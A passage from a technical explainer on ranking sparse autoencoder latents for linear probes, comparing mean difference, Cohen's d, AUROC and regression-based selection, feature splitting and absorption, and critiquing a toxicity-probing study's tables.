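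The results were almost identical. For most letters, one latent stood out, and the researchers expected any reasonable selection method to find it. They didn't test the mean difference, but a latent that activates strongly on words starting with "b" and rarely on others would also have a large gap between its class averages.

A large N also offers some protection. If the researcher keeps 1,024 latents, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did, a latent that ranks 30th when it should rank first still reaches the regression. This helps with latents that the score underrates, such as those in the toxicity example. But f₂ and the exclusive-or pair have true scores of zero, so they reach the regression only by chance or if the researcher keeps nearly every latent.

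There is also a good reason not to estimate the covariances. For 16,384 latents, S has about 134 million distinct entries. With AxBench's 144 training texts per concept, the estimated matrix has a rank of at most 142, so it has no inverse, and discriminant analysis cannot run without further assumptions. Ignoring the covariances introduces bias but avoids many noisy estimates. For the same reason, Guyon and Elisseeff describe ranking features one at a time as robust against overfitting. They add that the number of irrelevant features it can cope with may grow exponentially with the number of training examples.

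The assumption therefore does the most harm when the researcher has many labelled texts and keeps only a short list of features. With few texts, a method that accounts for covariance might do no better, because it would have to estimate the covariances from those same texts.

### Exemplar Partitioning, which clusters activations

Some researchers do look for concepts by clustering, and their methods work quite differently. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a cheap alternative to SAEs that divides the space of activations into regions. It uses leader clustering, in which the first example to arrive in an empty area becomes the permanent representative of a new group. The procedure has four steps:

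1. Take a sample of activations and compute their common centre. Subtract this centre from every activation and scale the result to length 1. Activations share a large common component, and without this step almost any two of them would look similar.
2. Measure the cosine distances between pairs of activations in the sample, and set a threshold at a chosen percentile of those distances. A lower percentile gives smaller and more numerous regions.
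3. Go through a large collection of text one batch at a time. If an activation is within the threshold of an existing representative, called an exemplar, it joins the region of the nearest one. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region.
4. Stop when a full batch, usually of 16,384 activations, produces no new region.

The procedure determines the number of regions, whereas the number of latents in an SAE is set in advance. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a threshold at the tenth percentile gave 203 regions, and one at the first percentile gave 20,295.

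Rumbelow avoided representing each region by a running average while building the regions, because such an average moves as the region grows. In her trials, this often led to huge regions that absorbed most of the data. An average may also be unlike any activation the model produces. She does store each region's average for later use.

Fixed exemplars make the result depend on the order of the data. Suppose three activations point at 0°, 20° and 40°, and the threshold is 25°. If the 0° activation comes first, the 20° activation joins its region and the 40° activation starts a second one. If the 20° activation comes first, the other two both join its region. A mean-difference ranking doesn't depend on order, because reordering the data doesn't change an average.

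Another difference from an SAE is that an activation belongs to a region as a whole. Rumbelow illustrates this with colour words. Suppose the activation at a colour word depends mostly on the colour, and less on the language of the sentence and the word's grammatical role. A high threshold might give one region per colour, containing both French and English words. Lower thresholds split these regions by language and then by grammatical role. No region corresponds to "French" alone, whereas an SAE could in principle have a latent for it.

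None of these four steps uses labels. Rumbelow uses them only afterwards, to find the regions that match a concept, and in one test she does this by mean difference. That test runs SAEBench's classification tasks with regions in place of latents. A region's value on a text is the share of the text's tokens that fall in it. If a region contains 12% of the tokens in the average positive text and 2% in the average negative one, its score is 0.10. The regions with the highest scores go to the probe. In this experiment, mean difference therefore selects among features that clustering has already produced.

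### The Deleuzian method, which clusters differences

Cornet and colleagues cluster something closer to the mean difference itself. They take their name from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who treated concepts as differences, and they look for differences between activations that recur across a dataset:

1. Pair the examples at random, so that each one appears once on either side of a subtraction, and subtract the activations in each pair. A dataset of 40,000 examples gives 40,000 differences, while using all pairs would give hundreds of millions.
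2. Project all the activations onto each difference and compute the skewness of the results, which is large when most values are near zero and a few are very high. If the skewness is negative, reverse the sign of the difference, since a direction and its opposite describe the same contrast.
3. Cluster the differences with k-means, giving each one a weight of 1 divided by its skewness.
4. Keep the average of each cluster as a concept direction. The main experiments used 6,144 clusters, eight times the number of neurons at the layer.

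The weights in step 3 prevent a few extreme differences from producing many near-copies of the same concept. Cornet and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, roughly the number of distinct directions in a set. For the language model DeBERTa on news text, the effective rank was below 6 without the weights and 182 with them.

In a special case, this procedure gives exactly the difference-in-means direction. Suppose the researcher has equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts and always subtracts a harmless text from a toxic one instead of pairing at random. If she then asks for a single cluster and leaves out the weights and sign changes, the cluster's centre is the average of all the differences, which equals m⁺ − m⁻. This case involves no real clustering, because the pairs are chosen using the labels and all the differences go into one cluster. Cornet and colleagues need k-means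 because they have no labels for grouping the differences.

They also make the same assumption about covariance by treating the plain difference between two activations as the best direction for separating them. To test whether this assumption worsened the results, they built a version without it. They estimated a covariance matrix for each activation in a pair from its 50 nearest neighbours, then replaced each direction with a quadratic function that uses both matrices.

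The more general version, which uses the covariances, did no better. Cornet and colleagues graded both versions by how well the best single concept predicted a label, where a lower loss is better. When the label was the artist of a painting, the loss was 0.0124 with the covariances and 0.0119 without them. When it was the genre, the losses were 0.1305 and 0.1230. They suggest that this may be because covariance matrices are difficult to estimate in so many dimensions. Their result concerns directions in an image model, not a ranking of latents, but anyone who tried to correct the mean-difference score with a full covariance matrix would face the same difficulty.

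## Choosing N and choosing between ranking rules

Researchers who distrust the mean-difference score can replace it without estimating a full covariance matrix. Some alternative rules still score each feature separately, but on a common scale. Others select features that work well together. How much the choice of rule matters depends partly on N, so it makes sense to test ranking rules and values of N together.

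### Scoring each feature on a common scale

Cohen's *d* divides the difference between the class averages by the feature's typical spread within a class:

*d* = |m⁺ − m⁻| / s,  s² = ((n⁺ − 1)s₊² + (n⁻ − 1)s₋²) / (n⁺ + n⁻ − 2).

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the feature's two class averages, n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of positive and negative texts, and s₊² and s₋² are the feature's variances within each class. This corrects the fault that put latent B first in the worked example, where B's average is 6 higher on the toxic texts but its standard deviation within a class is about 8.

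| Latent | Mean difference | Cohen's *d* | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5.7 | 1.00 |
| B | 6 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.00 (sign reversed) |
| D | 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Ranked by *d*, the order is A, C, D, B, so B falls from first place to last.

Two other formulas give much the same ranking. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* divides each latent by its standard deviation over all texts and then subtracts the class averages. With two classes, this always gives the same order as *d*. Welch's t-statistic divides the difference by its standard error, √(s₊²/n⁺ + s₋²/n⁻). If each class has n texts, |t| = *d*√(n/2), so the order is the same.

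Ranking by t has the advantage of giving each latent a p-value. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used t to find SAE latents that behave differently when GPT-2 small fails at a simple grammatical task. Some of the SAE's 24,576 latents would pass a significance test by chance, so the study applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction. At the 5% level, this requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/24,576, the next below 0.05/24,575, and so on until one fails. This strict correction made sense because a person then had to interpret every latent that passed.

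Dividing by the spread causes a different problem with SAE latents. Suppose a latent has the value v on a share a of the toxic texts and zero on all other texts. If the classes are large and of equal size,

*d* = √(2a / (1 − a)).

Because v cancels out, *d* does not depend on how strongly a latent activates. A latent with a value of 0.01 on 60% of toxic texts gets a *d* of 1.73 and outranks one with a value of 50 on half of them, which gets 1.41. Removing latents with negligible values before ranking by *d* avoids this problem.

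A researcher can also rank features by AUROC, using each feature's value as the score. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so one extreme text can't dominate it. But it too is higher for latents that are active on many positives. The latent in the formula above has an AUROC of 0.5 + a/2, which is only 0.55 if it is active on a tenth of the positives.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked latents by *d* and then repeated the whole analysis with AUROC. The average *d* of the selected latents was similar, and the conclusions did not change. Some agreement was likely because the AUROC ranking included only latents with a *d* of at least 0.3 and an AUROC of at least 0.6. The AUROC threshold also excludes any latent that is active on fewer than a fifth of the positives and on none of the negatives.

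Mutual information measures how much a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label, whatever the shape of the relationship. It can therefore give a high score to the neuron described earlier, whose average for French lay between its averages for German and Russian. A linear probe, however, couldn't pick out French using that neuron alone.

### Choosing features that work together

All of these rules would discard f₂, the latent that carries only noise but can cancel the noise in f₁. To keep it, a rule has to evaluate features jointly.

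*L1-regularised logistic regression* can do the ranking as well as the final classification. The researcher trains it on every feature at once, minimising

−Σ log P(correct label) + λ Σ |w_i|.

She ranks the features by |w_i|, keeps the top N and trains a new probe on them. The regression can give f₂ a large negative weight. If two latents are near-duplicates, using both adds little to the fit, so a short list wastes fewer places on duplicates. The drawback is that small changes in the data can decide which duplicate gets the weight. She should also put the features on a common scale first, because doubling a latent's values halves the weight it needs.

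*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* combines two rules to deal with the instability. It takes the top latents by mean difference, fits the regression repeatedly, and ranks each latent by its median position across the fits.

*The greedy Gaussian classifier*, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues introduced in 2020, fits a multivariate normal distribution to the features in each class. The researcher needs to fit these distributions only once, because she can get the classifier for any subset by deleting the other features' means and covariances. She first picks the feature that classifies best alone, then repeatedly adds the one that most improves the classifier. This can recover f₂ once f₁ is on the list. However, the procedure never revises an earlier choice, and it needs roughly normal features, which SAE latents are not because they are zero on most texts.

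*Optimal sparse probing* searches directly for the best set of N features. Gurnee and colleagues trained a support vector machine, which is a linear classifier, with at most N nonzero weights. Their solver raises a lower bound on the training loss of any such classifier until the bound meets the loss of the best one found. This guarantees that the set is optimal only for the training texts and one penalty strength, and the search is slow even for N below 10.

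For larger N they used *adaptive thresholding*, which trains a classifier on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest and repeats. One run gives a selection of neurons at each size it reaches. They recommend this method for trying many values of N, and the mean difference when speed matters most.

### How the rules compare on neurons

The early comparisons used neurons, not SAE latents. Antverg and Belinkov ranked neurons by mean difference, by the weights of a linear classifier, and by the greedy Gaussian method. They compared these rankings on grammatical attributes in nine languages at three layers of multilingual BERT, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. They also included the reverse of each ranking and a random order, and tested every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier.

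With the classifier held fixed, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking was best for large sets. The mean difference usually did worse than both. In about half of the combinations, one classifier with a random or reversed ranking beat the other classifier with its supposedly best ranking, so a fair comparison has to test every ranking with the same classifier.

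Gurnee and colleagues compared more rules on over 100 yes-or-no tasks, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These are their average F1 scores on held-out texts, at the best layer for each task:

| Rule | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
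| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 regression weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

With two classes, the F-statistic ranks features in the same order as Cohen's *d*. Dividing by the spread therefore made almost no difference here, despite its large effect on the invented latents. This result may not carry over to SAEs, because the spreads of SAE latents differ greatly, while neurons in the same layer may have fairly similar spreads.

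The design also favoured the mean difference, because a preliminary filter by that score kept only 1,024 neurons, or 50 for optimal sparse probing. This filter would probably have removed a neuron like f₂ before the other rules were applied. The small gaps in the table show that the rules give similar orderings of neurons that the mean difference already rates highly, but they don't rule out that the mean difference misses relevant neurons.

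### The comparison with controlled correlations

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a newer test in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences from a grammar, so they knew the correct labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject domain. They used 382,459 sentences for training, such as "The expert announces the parameters in recent days", and 1,007 for testing.

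The grammar controlled which concepts occurred together. For instance, it could make scientific sentences positive more often than chance, with a correlation anywhere from 0 to 1. The concepts were uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a rule that picked a positive-sentiment feature for the concept of science would score worse on the test.

On Pythia 70M, choosing features by L1 regression weights worked better than choosing them by mean difference at small N, but the mean difference generally became the better rule between N = 5 and N = 10. Each rule was scored by training a probe on the features it chose and measuring how strongly the probe's output correlated with the label.

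One possible explanation is that the regression avoids selecting near-duplicate features, which matters most when N is small. The L1 penalty also pushes most weights to or near zero, so the order of the lower-ranked features may be largely noise, whereas the mean difference still ranks them by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues' table shows the opposite pattern. The mean difference was ahead at N = 1 and 2, and regression weights led from N = 3 by a growing margin. The two studies differ in their texts, measure of success and initial filter, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Neither result supports a general rule that one method is better below some fixed N.

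Ranking rules with similar scores can also select very different features. *MoRFI* (2026) searched for latents that track a property as it increases step by step across a series of models, and kept those that rose or fell steadily. Ranking by the difference in means between the two ends of the series overlapped with only 18–41% of the selections, because it also chose latents with large but erratic changes. When *MoRFI* steered three models with high-scoring latents it had rejected, only 11%, 24% and 33% of those latents improved accuracy at all.

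### Comparing the selection with random features

A probe that does well on the top N features might have done just as well on N features chosen at random. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained probes to recognise parts of speech from BERT's neurons. With the top 30 neurons by mean difference, average accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.81 for 30 random neurons. With 100 neurons, the accuracies were 0.96 and 0.92. Without the random baseline, a reader would greatly overestimate how much the ranking contributed to the 0.96.

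They therefore proposed judging a ranking by how closely it agrees with other rankings. Of the six methods they tested, the mean difference agreed most with the rest. This is some evidence that its ranking is stable, but methods can also agree because they miss the same features.

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, show how much depends on the control. They looked for neurons that predict, before a model starts answering, whether its answer to a factual question will be false. Their score is a mean difference adapted to feed-forward neurons:

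R = |mean of δ over false answers − mean of δ over true answers| × ‖w_out‖.

Here δ is the neuron's output minus the value that enters its nonlinear step, and ‖w_out‖ is the length of the vector through which the neuron writes to the hidden state. They ranked the neurons of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and kept as many as the hidden state has dimensions, which is several thousand. The AUROC of a linear probe on each set was:

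| Neurons | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Lowest scores | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Low scores, high variance | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Random, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |

The top-scoring neurons did much better than the lowest-scoring ones but slightly worse than random sets in all three models. A random set of thousands of neurons includes many informative ones, and the top-scoring neurons may carry largely the same information.

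Derogar Odolou and colleagues then tested much smaller sets of 4 to 256 neurons on two other collections of questions. Most of the high-scoring neurons lay in later layers, so the selected neurons could beat random ones just because they came from better layers. To rule this out, the team drew 250 random sets of each size with the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set.

Selection is useful mainly for short lists of neurons, and not on every task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and list size, by the largest margin when the list was shortest. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, selection helped Mistral up to 64 neurons and Llama slightly up to 128, but never helped Qwen.

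Many SAE latents are active on almost no texts, so a random set of them would be easy to beat. A fairer control is a random set of latents that are active about as often as the selected ones. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) uses SAE latents to remove unwanted information from document vectors. It compares its selection with random latents and with random directions that don't come from the SAE. The random latents test the ranking, and the random directions test whether the dictionary itself helps.

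### Feature splitting

The right N depends on how far feature splitting has divided the concept among narrower latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

*A is for Absorption* found a simple case of feature splitting in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent corresponds to words that start with a lower-case L and another to words that start with a capital L. To find splits, the paper trains probes on one latent, then two, then three, and counts a split whenever an extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. F1 jumped when the second latent was added for L, but stayed roughly constant for the letter N.

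As with the ten kinds of toxic text, ranking by averages places latents for small parts of a concept too low, so latents for parts of unequal size can end up far apart in the list. Suppose 90% of the L words in a dataset are lower-case and the rest are capitalized, and each group has a latent with the value 5 on its own words and 0 elsewhere. The lower-case latent scores 4.5 and the capital one 0.5. Cohen's *d* leaves the same gap, with values of 4.2 and 0.47 by the formula above. The remedy is again a larger N, or separate labels for the parts.

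### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. A latent seems to represent a general concept but stays at zero on certain examples, where a more specific latent is active instead. *A is for Absorption* describes an example in another SAE for the same model. One latent is active on most words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but is zero on "short". A latent for the word "short" is active instead, and it also carries the information that the word starts with S. When the researchers removed the starts-with-S component from the "short" latent, ablating that latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

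The penalty on active latents causes this. Shi and colleagues give the simplest case, with two perpendicular unit directions, w₁ for "starts with S" and w₂ for "short". The activation is w₁ on other S words and w₁ + w₂ on "short". An SAE with one latent per direction reconstructs "short" by giving both latents the value 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. If the second latent instead has the direction (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and the value √2, the first can be zero on "short". The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty falls to about 1.41. An encoder direction of w₁ − w₂ is enough to give the first latent the value 1 on other S words and 0 on "short".

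*A is for Absorption* reports an experiment on a toy SAE with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

Such gaps barely change the mean-difference score. Suppose "short" makes up 2% of the S words in a dataset, and the general latent has the value 0 on "short" and 5 on all the others. Its score is 4.9 instead of 5, so it stays at the top and the ranking doesn't show the gap. In the real SAE, the "short" latent was about five times as strong as the general one, so in this example it would have the value 25 on 2% of the words and score 0.5.

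If twenty words behaved like this, the general latent would still score 3 but would miss 40% of the S words. Recovering them would take all twenty specific latents, each adding only 2%. A researcher using an F1 threshold of 0.03 for each extra latent could miss the pattern entirely.

The damage depends on how activations are pooled across tokens. If a text contains many words that reveal the concept, the general latent will probably be active on some of them, and the sum or maximum will reflect that. Using only the last token misses this activity unless the latent is also active there.

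*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Its absorption rate is the share of words, among those an ordinary probe recognises, where the letter's own latents are all zero and a single other latent clearly supplies the letter. This probably understates the problem, since it misses cases where several latents take over together or the general latent is only weakened. Shi and colleagues report that average rates reach about 0.35 and increase with dictionary size and sparsity. The same N may therefore not work for a larger SAE.

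Newer SAEs are designed to reduce both effects. *C²R* (2026) traces them to a penalty applied to each example separately, and adds a training term that encourages the SAE to use latents consistently across examples. It reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026), which learns hierarchies of features, still measures both effects on the first-letter task. Success on spelling is encouraging but may not carry over to a concept like toxicity, whose parts are much less clear-cut.

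### Sweeping N

Mueller and colleagues trained probes on increasing numbers of latents, selected by regression weight, to measure how many a concept needs. On most types of SAE, performance levelled off at around ten latents, even for concepts as simple as past tense. Each concept was spread over many latents, though most latents helped predict only one concept.

The exception was SAEs with a plain ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Their probes were still improving between 10 and 50 latents. In the ReLU SAEs trained for Gemma 2 2B, only about half of the latents were zero on a typical input, compared with more than 90% in the other types. This may explain why the concepts were less concentrated in a few latents.

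Ten is therefore a reasonable starting point, but not a default. Larger values can also do worse. On TriviaQA, Derogar Odolou and colleagues got their best results with 512 neurons for Mistral and 256 for the other two models, and adding thousands more did not help.

A workable procedure is:

1. Set the test texts aside and split the rest into folds, with a fresh ranking for each.
2. Train probes with N = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and so on, until the validation score stops improving. Choose the smallest N whose score is within the variation between folds of the best one.
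3. At that N, try a second ranking. Cohen's *d* costs almost nothing extra, while L1 regression weights take longer but can find features that only help in combination. Report both scores and how many features the two lists share.
4. Draw many random sets of N features, matched by layer and by how often the features are active. Report the average score and its spread.

The researcher should use the test texts only after that, and only once, to evaluate the chosen list and its controls. If the random feature sets do as well as the chosen list, the probe may still detect the concept well, but the list is not evidence that the model represents the concept in those particular features.

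## Comparing top-N selection with a classifier on every SAE latent

The largest possible N is the size of the whole dictionary. Ranking is then unnecessary, because the logistic regression receives every latent and training sets a weight for each one. If this classifier does much better than a probe on the top 20 latents, the short list is missing something useful.

Gallifant and colleagues compared the two approaches on toxic messages and recommended using every latent. In their tables, using every latent is only slightly better on average, and top-N selection is better at one of the three layers they tested. The classifiers also differed in ways other than which latents they used, so the ranking may not explain the gap.

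### The toxicity experiment

Gallifant and colleagues took activations from layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version, 9B-IT, and passed them through Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 131,000 latents. The input messages were in five languages, and each message was labelled as toxic or not. The paper's text lists French as one of the five, but its tables and figures report German instead. A second set of tests used English translations of the messages.

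They trained logistic regressions on three kinds of input:

- *All latents.* They summed each latent over the tokens of a message, then binarised it, replacing the sum by 1 if it was above 1 and by 0 otherwise.
- *The hidden state* at the last token, without an SAE.
- *The top 10, 20 or 50 latents* by mean difference.

The comparison used five-fold cross-validation and was repeated with between 5% and 100% of the training data. According to the text, F1 was 0.85–0.90 with all latents, 0.80–0.85 with the hidden state and 0.75–0.80 with the top N latents. By those figures, using only the top N latents instead of all of them lowers F1 by about 0.10.

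### Checking the text against the tables

The appendix tables show a much smaller difference. These are the macro F1 scores for messages in their original languages, with the third decimal for the top N taken from the first version of the paper by Gallifant and colleagues:

| Model and layer | All latents | Hidden state | Top N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, layer 9 | 0.759 | 0.772 | 0.724 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.764 |
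| 9B, layer 31 | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.785 |
| 9B-IT, layer 9 | 0.754 | 0.755 | 0.722 |
| 9B-IT, layer 20 | 0.784 | 0.770 | 0.735 |
| 9B-IT, layer 31 | 0.751 | 0.755 | 0.767 |

With the translated messages included, the average is 0.769 both for all latents and for the hidden state of a single token, which is 0.02 higher than the 0.749 for the top N latents.

None of these scores comes near 0.85. One likely reason is that the tables average over every pairing of a training language with a test language. In another table, classifiers for the 9B model averaged 0.93 when tested in the language they were trained on, and 0.74 when trained on English and tested on another language. Five of the 25 possible pairings use the same language twice, so the overall average would be about 0.78, close to the scores above. If this is right, most of the 0.02 gap comes from transfer between languages and is weak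 evidence about detecting toxicity in a single language.

The text also contradicts itself. It first says that top-N selection "consistently lags behind" the other two inputs, but a paragraph later it says that top-N selection has a higher mean F1 and a lower variance than the full dictionary. The first version of the paper contains only the first claim.

Neither claim fits the tables. Top-N selection has a lower mean than the full dictionary, but it doesn't consistently lag. At layer 31 it leads by 0.011 to 0.019 for both models, on both original and translated messages, while at layers 9 and 20 it trails by 0.030 to 0.049. Its scores also vary more across the table's layers and models, from 0.721 to 0.785, compared with 0.751 to 0.798 for the full dictionary. The claim about variance may refer to the spread across language pairs, which these tables don't give.

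A researcher who could choose the layer would use layer 20 for the full dictionary and layer 31 for the short list. She would then lose between 0.009 and 0.017 by using the short list.

There is little evidence even for the direction of the difference. Translating the messages changed no score by more than about 0.01, and the two models are closely related, so the twelve comparisons in the tables are closer to three independent ones. The full dictionary scores higher in two of those three. The tables also give no confidence intervals.

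A more basic problem is that the top-N columns for N = 10, 20 and 50 are identical. In the first version of the paper, they still agree to three decimals at layers 9 and 31 for both models. The same results probably ended up in all three columns by mistake, because adding 40 latents to a classifier would almost always change at least a few predictions. The table is therefore no evidence about the effect of N, although Gallifant and colleagues take the identical scores as a sign that a few latents can be enough. It is also unclear which N the scores belong to.

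### Other differences between the classifiers

Both classifiers learn from the labels, so the contrast Gallifant and colleagues draw between supervision and "naive clustering" can't explain why the classifier that uses the full dictionary performs better.

The number of inputs is a more plausible explanation. The classifier on every latent has at least 16,384 weights, while the classifier on the top N has at most 50. When Kantamneni and colleagues increased N from 1 to 512 with the same ranking rule, the AUROC rose steadily on almost every dataset. A classifier on 50 latents could therefore score lower than one on the full dictionary even if no other set of 50 would do better.

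Gallifant and colleagues found that the full-dictionary classifier did worse on their safety tasks with wider SAEs, whether or not they binarised the latents. A wider SAE gives the regression more weights to fit to the same number of texts, so it may fit more noise. A top-20 probe has 20 weights at any width, although its latents are selected from more candidates. Gallifant and colleagues note that an earlier blog post by Kantamneni and colleagues reported the opposite trend for mean-difference selection. In Kantamneni and colleagues' later paper, width made almost no difference.

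The classifier on the full dictionary also had the advantage of tuning. Gallifant and colleagues compared keeping all latents with keeping only the 20 or 50 largest at each token, with and without binarisation. In the toxicity experiment, they used the settings they had judged best. They describe no similar search for the top-N classifier.

Pooling also differs. Both SAE classifiers sum over all the tokens in a message, while the hidden-state baseline uses only the last token.

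### The effect of binarisation

The paper mentions binarisation only for the full dictionary, and its formula for the mean difference uses the summed values. The top-N classifier therefore apparently used unbinarised sums. This difference could matter as much as the number of latents.

After binarisation, a latent's mean-difference score is the share of toxic texts on which it is on, minus the share of harmless texts on which it is on, ignoring the sign. The four invented latents from the worked example show what this changes:

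| Latent | Toxic texts | Harmless texts | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| D | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.33 |

B falls from first to last, and the order becomes A, C, D, B, the same as under Cohen's *d*. Binarising before ranking can therefore stop latents with large values from dominating the list. It also puts all the latents on the common scale that a penalised regression needs.

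Binarisation loses information about how active a latent is. A latent that sums to 2 on harmless messages and 20 on toxic ones becomes 1 on both, which makes it useless to the classifier. When the values are sums over tokens, whether a latent exceeds the threshold also depends on the length of the text. A latent with the value 0.05 on every token exceeds 1 only in texts of more than 20 tokens, so its binarised value only shows whether the text is longer than that.

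The evidence on whether binarisation helps is mixed. On Gallifant and colleagues' text tasks, the full dictionary with binarisation did as well as the best setting that kept only the largest latents at each token, but binarisation could lower the score in those per-token settings. Kantamneni and colleagues tested binarisation on 60 datasets, using the 128 latents with the largest mean difference. Binarising each latent's maximum over the tokens, again with a threshold of 1, gave worse results than leaving the values unchanged. Elsewhere in the paper, they say only that binarisation "does not significantly help".

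These results don't necessarily conflict. A classifier with thousands of binarised latents may recover some of the lost information, for example if a severe insult turns on several latents that a mild one does not. A classifier with 128 latents has fewer ways to do this. The two studies also pooled tokens differently, and neither reports a comparison between a binarised short list and a binarised full dictionary.

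### Why the two top-20 lists differ

Gallifant and colleagues also compared which latents the two methods relied on. For layer 31 of the 9B-IT model, they counted how many of the full-dictionary classifier's top 20 latents were also in the top 20 by mean difference. The overlap shrank with more training data, and they describe it as eventually "washed out".

Two lists of 20 drawn at random from 16,384 latents would share 0.02 latents on average, so even one shared latent is more than expected by chance. A small overlap does not mean that either list is bad, because a regression weight, unlike a mean-difference score, measures what a latent adds when the classifier already has all the others.

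Suppose three near-duplicate latents for insults are each on in 60% of toxic messages, and a latent for a rare slur is on in 2% of them. None of the four is on in harmless messages. The mean difference is then 0.6 for each insult latent and 0.02 for the slur latent.

The full-dictionary classifier could instead rank the slur latent above the three insult latents. Gallifant and colleagues trained their classifiers with an L2 penalty, which is smaller when weight is divided among duplicate latents. A weight of 3 on one insult latent adds 3² = 9 to the penalty, but a weight of 1 on each of the three adds only 3. If no other latent identifies the messages with the slur, the slur latent's weight isn't divided, and with enough examples it can become larger than the weight on any single insult latent.

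The penalty may also explain why the overlap shrinks. Write the L2 penalty as (λ/2) Σ w_i², where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. Training ends at weights that satisfy

λ w_i = Σ_x (y_x − p_x) F_x(i),

where y_x is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one, p_x is the predicted probability that the text is toxic, and F_x(i) is the value of latent *i*. If the penalty is very strong, all the weights stay close to zero, and p_x is close to the overall share of toxic texts for every text. The sum then simplifies to

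w_i ≈ (n⁺n⁻ / λn) (m⁺_i − m⁻_i),

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of toxic and harmless texts, n is their total, and m⁺_i and m⁻_i are the latent's two class averages. A heavily penalised full-dictionary classifier therefore ranks latents by mean difference.

Adding data while keeping λ fixed makes the penalty matter less. The weights grow, and texts the classifier already gets right add little to the sum because y_x − p_x is close to zero for them. The weights then depend more on the difficult texts and on how the latents occur together, so the ranking moves away from the mean difference. If Gallifant and colleagues kept λ fixed, this would produce the pattern they found. Chance may also contribute, since accidental patterns in a small sample affect both lists.

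Different lists of top latents don't necessarily lead to different performance. In Gallifant and colleagues' results, the English and Russian classifiers for the 9B model shared only about 8 of their top 20 latents, yet the English one reached an F1 of 0.89 on Russian messages. Their suggestion that the different lists account for the performance gap between top-N selection and the full-dictionary classifier therefore doesn't follow. A more direct test would keep the number of inputs equal by training one probe on the 20 latents with the largest weights in the full-dictionary classifier and another on the top 20 by mean difference.

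### The exchange with Kantamneni and colleagues

Kantamneni and colleagues, whose main study found no consistent advantage for SAE probes, responded to the first version of the paper by Gallifant and colleagues. They accepted that using many tokens, binarising and keeping every latent might make SAE probes better than their own study had found. But they pointed out that the paper's hidden-state baseline used only one token, and argued that researchers should put as much effort into improving baselines as SAE probes.

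This mattered on one of their own datasets, where the task was to recognise hate speech, which is close to toxicity. With 128 latents from the same SAE, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.79 depending on how they pooled the tokens. An ordinary probe on the last token's activation reached 0.72, and one that learned how much weight to give each token reached 0.81. The best SAE probe therefore did better than the last-token baseline but worse than the baseline that used every token.

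This objection concerns the hidden state, not the choice between all latents and the top N. It makes the tie in the toxicity tables weaker evidence for the full dictionary, since the hidden state did equally well using one token. In the published version, Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that their results differ from those of Kantamneni and colleagues, and suggest that the task or the feature selection method may be responsible. They leave the question to future work.

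In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) consider the same disagreement. They note that both papers examined pooling, so whether pooling was used cannot explain it. They argue that finding the cause would require matching the model, data, feature selection and classifier.

### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison changes only the selection. The researcher uses the same model, layer, SAE, texts and training splits for every classifier, and merges the tokens in the same way. She then needs at least four classifiers, so that she can separate the effect of selection from the effect of binarisation. Suppose they gave these invented F1 scores:

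| | Binarised | Raw sums |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Top 20 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

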